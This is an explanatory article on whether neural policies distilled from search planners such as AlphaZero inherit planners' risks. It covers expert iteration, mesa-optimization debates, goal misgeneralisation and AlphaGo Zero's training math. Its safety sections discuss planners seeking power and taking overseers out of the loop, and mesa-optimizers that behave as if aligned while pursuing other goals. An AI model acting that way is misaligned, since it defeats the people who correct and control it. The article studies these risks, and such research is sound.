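# Policies distilled from search and whether they inherit the risks of planners

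## Planners, policies and what it would mean to inherit a risk

Distilling a policy from search means training a neural network to reproduce the choices of a program that plans. The program makes each choice by examining possible futures, which takes time. The network learns from a large record of those choices and can then choose in one quick calculation, without searching. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Engineers have applied the same idea to robots and language models. Distillation matters for AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that plan, and it is not obvious which of a planner's dangers a network inherits by copying it.

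### The parts of an agent

A policy is a function that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network. A reward is a number that scores what happens at a single step, and a value estimate is a forecast of the total reward still to come. A chess position can bring no reward, because nobody has won yet, and still have a high value for the side that is about to win.

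A world model predicts what situation will follow from an action. An explicit planner generates possible courses of action, uses the model to predict where each one leads, scores the results and picks the best. Engineers can record these steps. Tree search is planning that explores branching sequences of moves. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses, runs repeated simulations and steers them towards the moves that look promising so far.

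Model-based agents choose actions by predicting their results, while model-free agents act directly from a learned policy or value estimate. Model-free agents avoid the errors that build up when a system predicts many steps ahead, but they are less flexible because, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), their policies are typically tied more closely to the particular reward used in training.

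### Copying a planner

Distillation means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher is a planner, the result is amortised planning. The designers run the search during training, so each later decision takes little compute. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, then the strongest chess engine.

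Researchers usually measure such a network's strength with an Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about three points out of four. A rating only has meaning relative to the opponents it was measured against. Ruoss and colleagues' best network was rated 2895 in fast online games against humans but 2299 against other programs.

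The teacher may give the student only the move its search chose, or it may also pass on how the search rated the alternatives. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that different outputs of a finished search preserve different amounts of information about the decision.

Expert iteration copies search into a policy repeatedly instead of once. The policy suggests moves to a search, the search improves on them, and the policy learns to copy the improved choices, which gives the next search a better start. AlphaZero uses this kind of loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes tree search as finding new plans and a network as generalising them. The search cannot generalise because, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, it plans strong actions from one position and learns nothing that carries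 over to a different one.

In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) distilled a planner for simulated walking robots into a policy that needed no planning, with no measurable loss of performance. The planner worked by choosing a short sequence of movements, carrying out the first, and then planning again. Policies that learned from the planner's data by reinforcement learning alone did not work reliably once the planner was removed. The successful method combined reinforcement learning with direct imitation. The planner also depended heavily on a policy to suggest movements. With generic suggestions and a perfect simulator, it scored only about 10 on the task of moving a 20-joint robot through a series of target poses, where near-optimal performance is about 730. In practice, planners and policies are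 often used together, so the planner being distilled already contains much of the policy that learns from it.

### Why planners are thought risky

The designers of a planner supply an objective and a model, and the search returns the course of action that scores highest, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. This makes planners useful, but it also means that anything missing from the objective has no effect on the choice. Suppose a hospital scores a delivery robot only on minutes per delivery. A search over routes may well return a shortcut through the intensive-care ward, a harmful route that nobody foresaw but that fully serves the stated goal.

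The main concern about more capable planners is that a search over long enough plans might lead them to seek money, access and freedom from interference whatever their goal, because these help with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the designers intended is a much narrower target. The paper adds that agents with long horizons seem more likely than short-sighted ones to keep power after it has served its purpose.

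Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that if people build an advanced system to maximise its reward and may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take those people out of the loop. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. They expect that testing would probably miss this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, and propose that governments forbid developers to build those agents. The argument applies only if a planner is good enough to find such a plan and has an opportunity to carry it out. To apply such a rule, regulators would also have to decide whether a network that has copied a planner's choices counts as a planning agent.

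Planners can also go wrong for the more mundane reason that the world model they search against contains mistakes. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes how the optimiser tends to select plans that rely on the model's errors in regions its training did not cover. If the hospital robot's map shows a staircase as a ramp, the planner will rate the staircase as a very good short cut. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

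Explicit planning also has a safety advantage. As *SAFER* points out, the program contains the objective at decision time, so engineers can extend the objective, for example with a penalty for bad worst-case results, and the next plan will reflect the change. Nothing in the training procedure prevents a distilled policy from losing this advantage while keeping the planner's harmful strategies.

### A delivery robot

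A small example shows where planners and policies differ. A hospital robot starts in the lobby with a parcel for the clinic. Delivering it earns 10 points, and each minute of travel subtracts 1. The north corridor takes 3 minutes and the south corridor takes 5. The robot can instead leave the parcel and collect letters from the mailroom, 2 minutes away, for 4 points. The planner calculates totals of 7 points for the north corridor, 5 for the south and 2 for the mailroom, so it sends the robot north.

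Engineers record thousands of the planner's decisions, made at locations throughout the building, and train a network to produce the same decisions from the robot's position and camera image. On an ordinary day, nobody watching the robot could tell whether the planner or the network was steering.

| Situation | North | South | Mailroom | Planner's choice | Policy's choice before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
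| Ordinary day | 7 | 5 | 2 | North | North |
| Parcel no longer wanted | −3 | −5 | 2 | Mailroom | North |
| North door locked | Impossible | 5 | 2 | South | North, as far as the door |

When the clinic cancels its order, an operator changes one number in the planner from 10 to 0, and the robot's next trip is to the mailroom. The policy contains no such number. Its inputs haven't changed, so it keeps sending the robot north with a worthless parcel. To correct this, the engineers have to run the planner with the new value, record its new decisions and retrain the network.

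The locked door is less clear-cut. With an old map, the planner would also send the robot straight to the door, but once the map is right, it switches to the south corridor. What the policy does depends on its training. If the recorded trips included no locked doors, the network may go on choosing "forward". If they included many, and the camera can see the lock, the network may have learned to turn the robot round, which looks exactly like replanning from the outside. Similarly, when the parcel is cancelled, a network that received the parcel's value as an input and trained on many different values might switch to the mailroom at once. Flexible behaviour within the range of training is therefore weak evidence of planning, and rigid behaviour may only mean that the network never received a relevant fact.

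*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a real test with much the same structure. An agent first learns a world with two destinations, worth 4 points and 2 points. The experimenters then cut the better one to 1 point and let the agent discover this only while confined to a small area around that destination. Afterwards they start it midway between the two and see where it goes. The score counts the training steps the agent needs before it reliably heads for the other destination, weighted by how often it still fails. On a small grid, a model-based method with thorough planning scored 0 because it switched immediately, while a standard model-free learner scored about 14,900. On a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the model-free learner scored about 7,300. MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches over a model it has learned for itself, scored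 about 2,200 at its best setting, so it did not switch at once even though it plans.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that two other well-known model-based systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapt poorly to a local change. They suspect that MuZero adapts poorly partly because training updates its value estimates only for the situations the agent visits, so its search looks a few steps ahead and then relies on outdated estimates. In one of their grid experiments, two flawed model-based methods did worse than the model-free learner. The learner kept going to the devalued destination and collected its 1 point, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A model-based method therefore doesn't necessarily have a planner's flexibility, especially when it relies on learned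 estimates.

Psychologists use devaluation in the same way, to separate habits from goal-directed action. In the two human experiments of *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people who showed fewer signs of model-based learning were more likely to keep acting for an outcome that had lost its value. Whether rats do the same can depend on how much they have practised. Rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed much less once experimenters had made the food nauseating, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Distillation resembles the longer training because it turns a choice that depended on its result into a response to a situation.

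### Four separate questions

"Inheriting the risks of a planner" could mean several things, and a network might do one of them without the others.

1. Does the policy keep the planner's strategies?
2. Does it still compute ahead?
3. Does it still pursue outcomes when circumstances change?
4. What can an overseer still read?

A network distilled from a planner can inherit the planner's strategies without inheriting anything else. If the planner's search found a route through intensive care, a network that has learned only that route does as much harm by following it as the planner would.

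A network has learned look-ahead if its internal calculation represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Researchers disagree about whether training on search tends to go further and produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective. Neither removing the external search nor observing strong play settles that question.

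Some theory suggests that capable policies hold at least the raw material for planning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, and that fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe this agent's choices can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. If an action truly leads to a given next situation with probability *P*, the error of the reconstruction is at most

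√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a fifty-fifty transition and an agent that performs perfectly on sequences of 51 sub-goals, the bound is 0.1, and it shrinks further for longer sequences. The result applies only to agents that can take on many goals, which excludes a network trained on a single delivery round. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transitions from agents that pursue only immediate results. They state that a policy can encode a world model without using it for planning.

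The third question concerns consequentialist behaviour, which means choosing actions for their expected results and changing them when those results change. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that purposeful behaviour does not require planning. It compares a trained model-free policy, which looks up actions without reflection, to human habits, which philosophers and courts can still treat as intentional. That may be the right standard for assigning responsibility, but the devaluation test is more useful for predicting what a system will do, because a policy that keeps heading north after the parcel has lost its value will also not invent new ways to deliver it.

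The planner's log shows an overseer three routes with their totals, and that north won because 7 is more than 5. In modern planners, many of the scores come from neural networks, so an overseer can see that an option scored well but not why. The log still records which options the system considered and rejected, while a policy's output does not. Richens and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a procedure that recovers a world model from an agent's choices alone by presenting it with pairs of incompatible goals and noting which one it pursues. They tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, where it worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

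## Arguments over whether a policy trained on search is still a planner

Researchers disagree about how much planning a network still does after it has learned to copy a planner's choices. Some argue that distillation produces a different and safer kind of system because the network stays close to the behaviour it learned from. Others argue that a network cannot play a hard game well unless it has learned to do some of the search internally. Many of these arguments come from informal forum posts and their comments, and most predate the experiments that could test them.

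### Direct and amortised optimisation

The first view rests on a distinction from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimiser works on the problem in front of it. In a situation *x*, with a set *A* of possible actions, it computes

choice(*x*) = arg min over *a* in *A* of *L*(*x*, *a*),

where *L* is a loss, a score that is lower for better results, and "arg min" means the option with the lowest score. Tree search approximates this, since it can rarely examine every possibility.

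An amortised optimiser does its work in advance. It starts with a dataset *D* of situations, each paired with a good action, and a network *f* whose behaviour depends on adjustable weights *φ*. Training looks for the weights

*φ*′ = arg min over *φ* of the average of *ℓ*(*a*, *f*(*x*; *φ*)) over all pairs (*x*, *a*) in *D*.

Here *ℓ* measures how far the network's output is from the recorded action. After training, the system responds to each new situation by computing *f*(*x*; *φ*′), with no further optimisation.

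The first formula selects an action and the second selects weights. The original loss *L* does not appear in the second formula and influenced the weights only through the planner's recorded actions. Cancelling the parcel in the hospital example therefore redirects the planner at once but leaves the policy unchanged.

A safety argument follows from this distinction. With enough computing time, a direct optimiser can find actions unlike anything it has done before, whereas an amortised system is limited by how well its network generalises, and neural networks generalise poorly to situations very different from their training data. Extra computing power mostly helps the network fit that data more closely. If the data contain almost no dangerous behaviour, a closer fit makes the system safer, and the main remaining danger is mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

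Whether this is reassuring depends on who produced the data. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects an AI that searches for actions to bring about some outcome to be ruthless by default, because such algorithms use any means available, so that a rule against lying in effect only discourages getting caught. He argues that an AI that becomes capable by imitating skilled humans is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates are not. The same reasoning suggests that a policy trained to imitate a planner would tend to be ruthless, because it imitates the kind of system Byrnes expects to be ruthless.

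A network that closely fits the hospital planner's records will also learn any trips through intensive care in them. Engineers could delete those trips from the dataset, but they would first have to recognise them as harmful, which is no easier than vetting the planner's own choices.

Expert iteration weakens the argument further because each round changes the training data. A policy may stay close to its latest data and still end up, after a hundred rounds, far from anything its designers have seen. A narrower version of the argument still holds, but only if the network does no searching of its own. Once training stops and engineers remove the search, a purely amortised policy cannot look for a harmful shortcut that the planner never found.

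### The case for search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that some networks will search internally, which would make them mesa-optimizers. The definition depends on how a network computes its output, not on how good the result is. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

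Hubinger and colleagues start from the premise that good performance requires a certain amount of optimisation, which can happen during training or while the network runs. Training has to produce rules that work in every situation the network may meet, while a search only has to solve the present one. Positions in chess, Go and shogi are so varied that good rules for all of them are hard to find, and in 2019 the best programs for these games used explicit tree search. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if a plain network could learn to play chess well, within reasonable limits on computing, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

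They illustrate the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training supplies a total of *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. Building a network that can itself apply *s* bits in any situation uses up *c*(*s*) of that total, and training spreads the rest evenly over the *N* situations. The best design is then the one whose *s* maximises

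(*P* − *c*(*s*)) / *N* + *s*.

If *P* is 1,000 and an internal search that gives 20 bits per situation uses up 600 of that, then with ten kinds of situation, rules learned in advance do better, giving 100 bits per situation against 60 for the network with a search. With a hundred kinds, the network with a search does better, giving 24 bits against 10. Internal search has the advantage once *N* exceeds *c*(*s*)/*s*, which is 30 here. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. For chess, the most doubtful is that the situations have nothing in common, since a rule about exposed kings is useful in a great many positions.

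Other conditions affect whether training produces a mesa-optimizer. A preference for models with short descriptions makes one more likely, because a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Larger networks, memory for intermediate results, and tasks that involve predicting people, who themselves plan, also make one more likely. Narrow tasks and penalties on computing time make one less likely. Because training improves a network in small steps, it may never assemble a search algorithm if a partial one is useless.

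A network distilled from a game-playing search only partly meets these conditions. The positions vary enormously, but a typical network passes each one through a fixed number of layers and stores no intermediate results for later. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which plays strongly without an external search, is close to the case the argument describes, so either it does something like a search internally or the argument is wrong about chess.

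### Rules of thumb and a fixed budget

Hubinger and colleagues posted this part of their work online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. A reader there argued that, with enough capacity and training, a network could play chess well using a very large collection of learned rules of thumb rather than search. The reader also suspected that a network that did search would stop searching if it were made larger.

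Another reader replied with a game in which rules of thumb seem useless. In one version, the player starts with a random string and adds an A or a B each turn. A standard scrambling function then replaces the result with a new string that looks random. After ten turns, the player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. A search can try all 1,024 possible sequences, but the player can't tell which letter is better by looking at the current string. The first reader accepted the example and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic".

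The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the point about short descriptions. Human programmers like short programs because they have limited time to write them, and a search is often the shortest program that solves a problem. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts a calculation whose size the designers have already fixed, at perhaps 50 consecutive steps. Any part of that calculation used to compare candidate moves is unavailable for judging the position well. The essay therefore predicts that training will favour something like a bundle of rules of thumb in most cases, but not for tasks such as random mazes, which offer no shortcuts.

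In the discussion that followed, the essay's author doubted that AlphaZero's policy network searched, but thought it might fail in unfamiliar positions the way a search does, because it is "literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search". Another participant answered that the network definitely did search, and more clearly than any other current system. They disagreed partly because they defined "search" differently. The author meant a process that compares a number of candidates and returns the best, while the other participant had a broader definition. Under either definition, the author's suggestion matters for safety because it means that a distilled policy could share a planner's characteristic errors without planning.

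*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a position in between. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and must rely on instincts shaped by years of working through variations. The essay predicts that networks will mix such instincts with fragments of search. A clean search repeats the same step many times, which would waste space in a network with a fixed number of layers because each layer would need its own copy of that step. On this account, the ability to plan grows gradually from one model to the next, with no clear point at which a network becomes a planner.

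A related dispute concerns how much search a network can replace, by whatever means. In an earlier essay, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes gave Monte Carlo tree search as an example of a computation that neural networks could perform only very inefficiently. He later narrowed the claim to particular network designs and thanked the writer Gwern Branwen. The objection to the original claim is that the network in a program like AlphaZero already picks good moves most of the time without search. The search mainly catches occasional blunders, where the network's top-ranked move fails a few moves later, and a larger network with more training can learn to avoid those as well.

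Researchers have since measured this trade-off between training and search in the board game Hex. If the objection is right, removing search from a system does not firmly limit its abilities, because more training can make up the difference. It would still be unclear whether the larger network avoids blunders by looking ahead or by recognising the patterns that precede them.

### Networks that already have a search around them

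In expert iteration, the policy learns alongside a search that already looks ahead, so planning inside the network might be redundant. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that built-in optimisation, such as a hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, might reduce the benefit of a mesa-optimizer because it leaves less optimising for the network to do.

This argument is weaker for expert iteration, which trains the policy to predict the move that search will choose after looking many moves ahead. A network that can work out some of the same variations will predict the search better, so training favours whatever look-ahead fits into its layers. The same applies to a value network that learns to forecast the results of games played with search. The surrounding search does make internal planning less necessary for playing well, so the argument would be strong if training rewarded the network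 only for the playing strength of the whole program.

Planning is more obviously useful to a network that must act without search, and researchers have found it in one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Acting for consequences without planning

Much of the worry about planners concerns their behaviour, and a system may be able to behave the same way without planning. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an essay that links goal-directed behaviour to model-based agents and habit to model-free ones. Shah agreed that model-based agents typically pursue goals, but added that powerful model-free agents usually seem to as well, citing AlphaZero without its tree search, the Dota 2 player OpenAI Five, and the StarCraft II player AlphaStar. He sees a continuum between habit and goal-directed thinking.

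In Shah's own account, which the essay quotes, an agent is goal-directed if some goal lets an observer predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This definition doesn't specify how the agent computes its choice.

Model-free agents can also be said to act for consequences because an agent that follows its value estimates can give up a small reward now for a larger one later. A chain of such choices amounts to an implicit plan. The plan goes out of date when circumstances change, as it did for the model-free learner in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Such an agent behaves as a consequentialist within the range of its training but not outside it, at least until it has learned again.

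Behaviour that looks like planning does not show that a system plans. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats Shah's example of two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically, although one works out every continuation and the other looks up the right move in a giant table. Such a table is impractical for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so a network that plays well in positions it has never seen must be doing something more general. It could be searching or applying a good set of rules, and its games may be consistent with either.

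### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one, because both goals fitted its training data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching red things earns the same reward as reaching doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the trained agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

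"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the example of a maze agent that seeks red objects instead of doors to explain how a mesa-optimizer could search for the wrong thing. But the failure doesn't require search, since a network that had simply learned to follow corridors and turn towards red patches would make the same mistake. In a similar environment, where an agent needs keys to open chests, a small network that does no explicit search can learn to head for the nearest key even when there are no chests left to open.

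Distillation can introduce this fault even when the planner's objective is correct. Suppose the clinic in the hospital example is the only department with green doors. The planner sends the robot to the clinic because the delivery is worth 10 points. The network trains only on the camera images and the planner's choices, so it may learn to steer towards green doors. If the hospital then paints the pharmacy's doors green, the network may deliver parcels to the pharmacy, while the planner would still find the clinic on its map. An engineer would not find this fault by inspecting the planner's objective, because it arose during distillation.

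Whether the network searches internally still affects how much damage a wrong goal can do. A policy that steers towards green doors by habit will fail at the first obstacle it has not learned to handle. A mesa-optimizer with the same goal would search for a way round it, and might find one that nobody had anticipated. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about the extreme case of a capable mesa-optimizer that has the wrong goal but learns to behave as if it had the right one.

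### Whether a planner is easier to understand

One argument for keeping the explicit planner is that researchers can read the cause of each action directly from its log, as they could for the hospital robot's choice of route. With a policy, they have to infer what the system is aiming at, if anything, from the activity of a large network.

The argument assumes that the world model, the scoring function and the search perform separate tasks. If engineers train them together, the world model could start to produce predictions that steer the planner instead of describing the world, and the log would then be misleading as an explanation. The world model may also be a neural network that represents each future situation as a long list of numbers, which makes the predicted situations as opaque as the scores. Such a planner might still be easier to understand than a policy, but it would not be easy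 to understand.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises a different objection, that a program can be easy to read but hard to predict. One of its examples is a rule for generating numbers: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The rule is easy to follow, but few people would guess that a sequence starting at 27 climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The essay suggests that a search with a simple objective may be similarly unpredictable, and that a network trained by gradient descent may turn out to be more predictable even though nobody can read it. The case for preferring the planner is therefore stronger for an overseer who wants to check individual decisions than for one who wants to predict how the system will behave in new situations.

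### What experiments should find

The views lead to different predictions about a strong policy trained on search, although some of these predictions are about its internal calculation and others only about its performance.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Amortised systems differ in kind from planners | The network does not search over future moves, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations stays close to what it learned |
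| Hard games require internal search | The network compares future moves and uses the comparison to choose, which lets it adapt to new positions at once |
| A fixed budget favours rules of thumb | The network contains many specialised rules and compares few candidates, except in tasks without shortcuts |
| Networks mix instincts with fragments of search | Researchers find traces of look-ahead, but no single procedure that the network repeats, and the traces differ from game to game |
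| An external search removes the incentive to plan | Networks trained alongside a search plan less than similar networks trained to act alone |
| Training can absorb what search does | Larger networks with more training need less search to reach the same strength |

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes the most specific predictions. One is that a network trained on small knapsack problems, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will not rediscover either of the standard exact methods. Another is that GPT-3, an early large language model, would use different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one search algorithm could handle both games. A reader expected a network to learn an exact method for the knapsack problem if it had enough layers for the steps involved. The reply was that such a result would be a substantial reason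 to change position.

Measuring playing strength can test the last view in the table, but it can't distinguish between the first four. To do that, researchers have to intervene inside the network. They can alter its representation of a later move and check whether its present choice changes, as one group has done with the chess program Leela Chess Zero. A change would count against the view that the network never looks ahead. To establish that the network searches in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, researchers would also have to show that it compares several options and selects one by its score on an internal objective.

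## AlphaGo Zero: how a network learns to reproduce its own search

Expert iteration trains a neural network, called the apprentice, to copy the moves of an expert, which is usually a tree search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* introduced a version in which the apprentice first plays against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert searches each position and records what it would play, and a new apprentice trains on those records before guiding the next round of searches. Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice guiding it, and on how much of that improvement the next apprentice learns. In the board game Hex, a network trained to copy a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations per move roughly matched it, winning 87 of 162 games. When the same network guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games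 against the plain search.

DeepMind independently developed the same loop and applied it to Go, using roughly 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its more general successor, AlphaZero.

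### One search

AlphaGo Zero's network receives the current board position, the last few positions and whose turn it is. It outputs a list **p** of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a value *v* between −1 and 1, a forecast of the result for the player to move.

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the tree stores the number of visits *N*, the total value *W* of those visits, the average value *Q* = *W*/*N*, and the prior *P*, which is the probability the network gave the move. Each simulation has four steps.

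1. Selection. Starting at the current position, the program follows the move with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. *U* is an exploration bonus, *U*(*s*, *a*) = *c*ₚᵤ𝒸ₜ · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(total visits to *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), where *c*ₚᵤ𝒸ₜ is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.
2. Expansion. The program adds the new position to the tree, with zero visits for each of its legal moves and the network's probabilities as their priors.
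3. Evaluation. The network's value *v* for the new position serves as an estimate of how the game would end from there.
4. Backing up. The program goes back along the path it took, adding one visit to each move and updating its average value, with the sign of *v* reversed for the opponent's moves.

The bonus is large for moves that have a high prior and few visits. Early simulations therefore go mostly where the network points, and later ones increasingly go to the moves with the best average values. In self-play AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It then computes a search probability for each move from the visit counts:

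π(*a*) = *N*(*a*)^(1/τ) / Σ *N*(*b*)^(1/τ), summing over all moves *b*.

For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the temperature τ is 1 and the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, τ is close to zero, so the program plays the most visited move.

### What the network trains on

When a game ends, the program has a record (*s*, **π**, *z*) for each position. Here **π** is the list of search probabilities, and *z* is +1 if the player to move in *s* went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

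*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the network's forecast. The second, −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two match. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and *c* is 0.0001. This small penalty on large weights discourages the network from fitting quirks of particular games.

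*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that "becomes its own teacher". After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search. It replaces that network only if it wins more than 55% of the games. The best network then generates the games for the next round of training.

### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives A the highest probability, but a search of 100 simulations makes most of its visits to C.

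| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Training target (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 70 | 0.7 |

Before training, the cross-entropy is

−(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.10 + 0.12 + 1.61 ≈ 1.83.

Nearly all of the cross-entropy comes from C, to which the network had given very little probability. Halfway to the target, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the cross-entropy is about 0.99. It reaches its minimum of about 0.80 when the network's probabilities match the target. It can't fall to zero because the target spreads probability over several moves.

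The program could instead record only that the search chose C. The loss would then start at about 2.30 and reach zero when the network gave C a probability of 1, and A and B would count as equally wrong. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compared the two kinds of target in Hex. Both networks failed to predict the search's top move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them and the loss penalizes the network less for confusing them, so training can concentrate on positions where a mistake does more harm.

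### What the target leaves out

The visit counts are a very short summary of the search. Suppose that in the example, move A captures a stone, but the opponent's best reply traps a larger group. Suppose also that the average values are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.39 for C, which correspond to winning chances of about 55%, 55% and 70%.

| | In the finished tree | In the training target |
|---|---|---|
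| Value of each move | 0.10, 0.10 and 0.39 | Omitted |
| Expected replies | The line of play the search considers most likely after each move | Omitted |
| Rejected lines | A, with the reply that traps the group and the values after it | A share of 0.2 for A, without the reason |
| Amount of search | 100 simulations | Omitted: 10,000 simulations could give the same shares |

In Go, a search of 1,600 simulations can add up to 1,600 positions to the tree. Each position stores four numbers for every legal move, so the tree can hold well over a million numbers, while the target has only 362. The game's result *z* restores little of the missing information because it is a single number, the same for every position in the game except for its sign.

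A one-player game in Frankston and Howard (2026), *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, shows why the omitted continuation can matter. Going left ends the game with 1 point. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 points and right gives 2. With 1,003 simulations, the paper's variant of tree search gives going right a probability of 98.4%, because its estimate for that move is based on going right again. The target for the opening choice contains only that preference. A network that copied it perfectly but chose left or right with equal probability at the second choice would average −0.5 points after going right. Going right at the start is better than going left only if the network also goes right at the second choice more than 80% of the time.

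AlphaGo Zero's training also covers later positions, but each is a separate example, and the loss doesn't require the network to learn a whole plan. A player using search can start a difficult line because it will search again at every move, but the network playing without search may start the same line and fail to finish it.

### Why each round stays close to the network

A and B have the same value in the example, yet A received twice as many visits. The reason is that the network had given A twice the probability. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that this is a general property of AlphaZero's search. Its visit shares approximate the probabilities *y* that maximise

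Σ *Q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ · KL(*p*, *y*).

The sum is the average value of a move picked according to *y*. KL(*p*, *y*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*y*(*a*)) measures how far *y* departs from the network's prior *p*, and is zero when they are the same. The search therefore behaves approximately as if it were maximising value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty's weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is now the total number of simulations, so a longer search can move further from the prior.

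The exact solution is

*y*(*a*) = λ *p*(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *c*ₚᵤ𝒸ₜ = 1 and 100 simulations, λ is about 0.1, and the values 0.10, 0.10 and 0.39 give probabilities of about 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, as in the table. The selection rule produces this result because each new simulation goes to the move where one more visit would raise the objective fastest. Frankston and Howard point out that the exact solution makes *Q* + *U* equal for all moves, if one ignores the 1 in the denominator of *U*. After the 100 simulations in the example, the sums are already close, at 0.39, 0.37 and 0.40.

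Each round of copying thus shifts the network's move probabilities a limited step towards the moves to which the search assigns higher values. The steps accumulate because the result of one round is the prior for the next. If the values stay fixed and the network copies each target perfectly, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 60% | 30% | 10% |
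| After copying one search of 100 simulations | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| After copying a second search of 100 simulations | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| Single search of 1,600 simulations with the original network | 5% | 3% | 92% |

Here, running two short searches, with the network trained to copy the first before the second begins, has the same effect as running one search eight times their combined length. This saving makes the loop attractive, and iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems under human oversight, is modelled on the loop. Repeating the loop can also move a policy far from its starting point despite the penalty.

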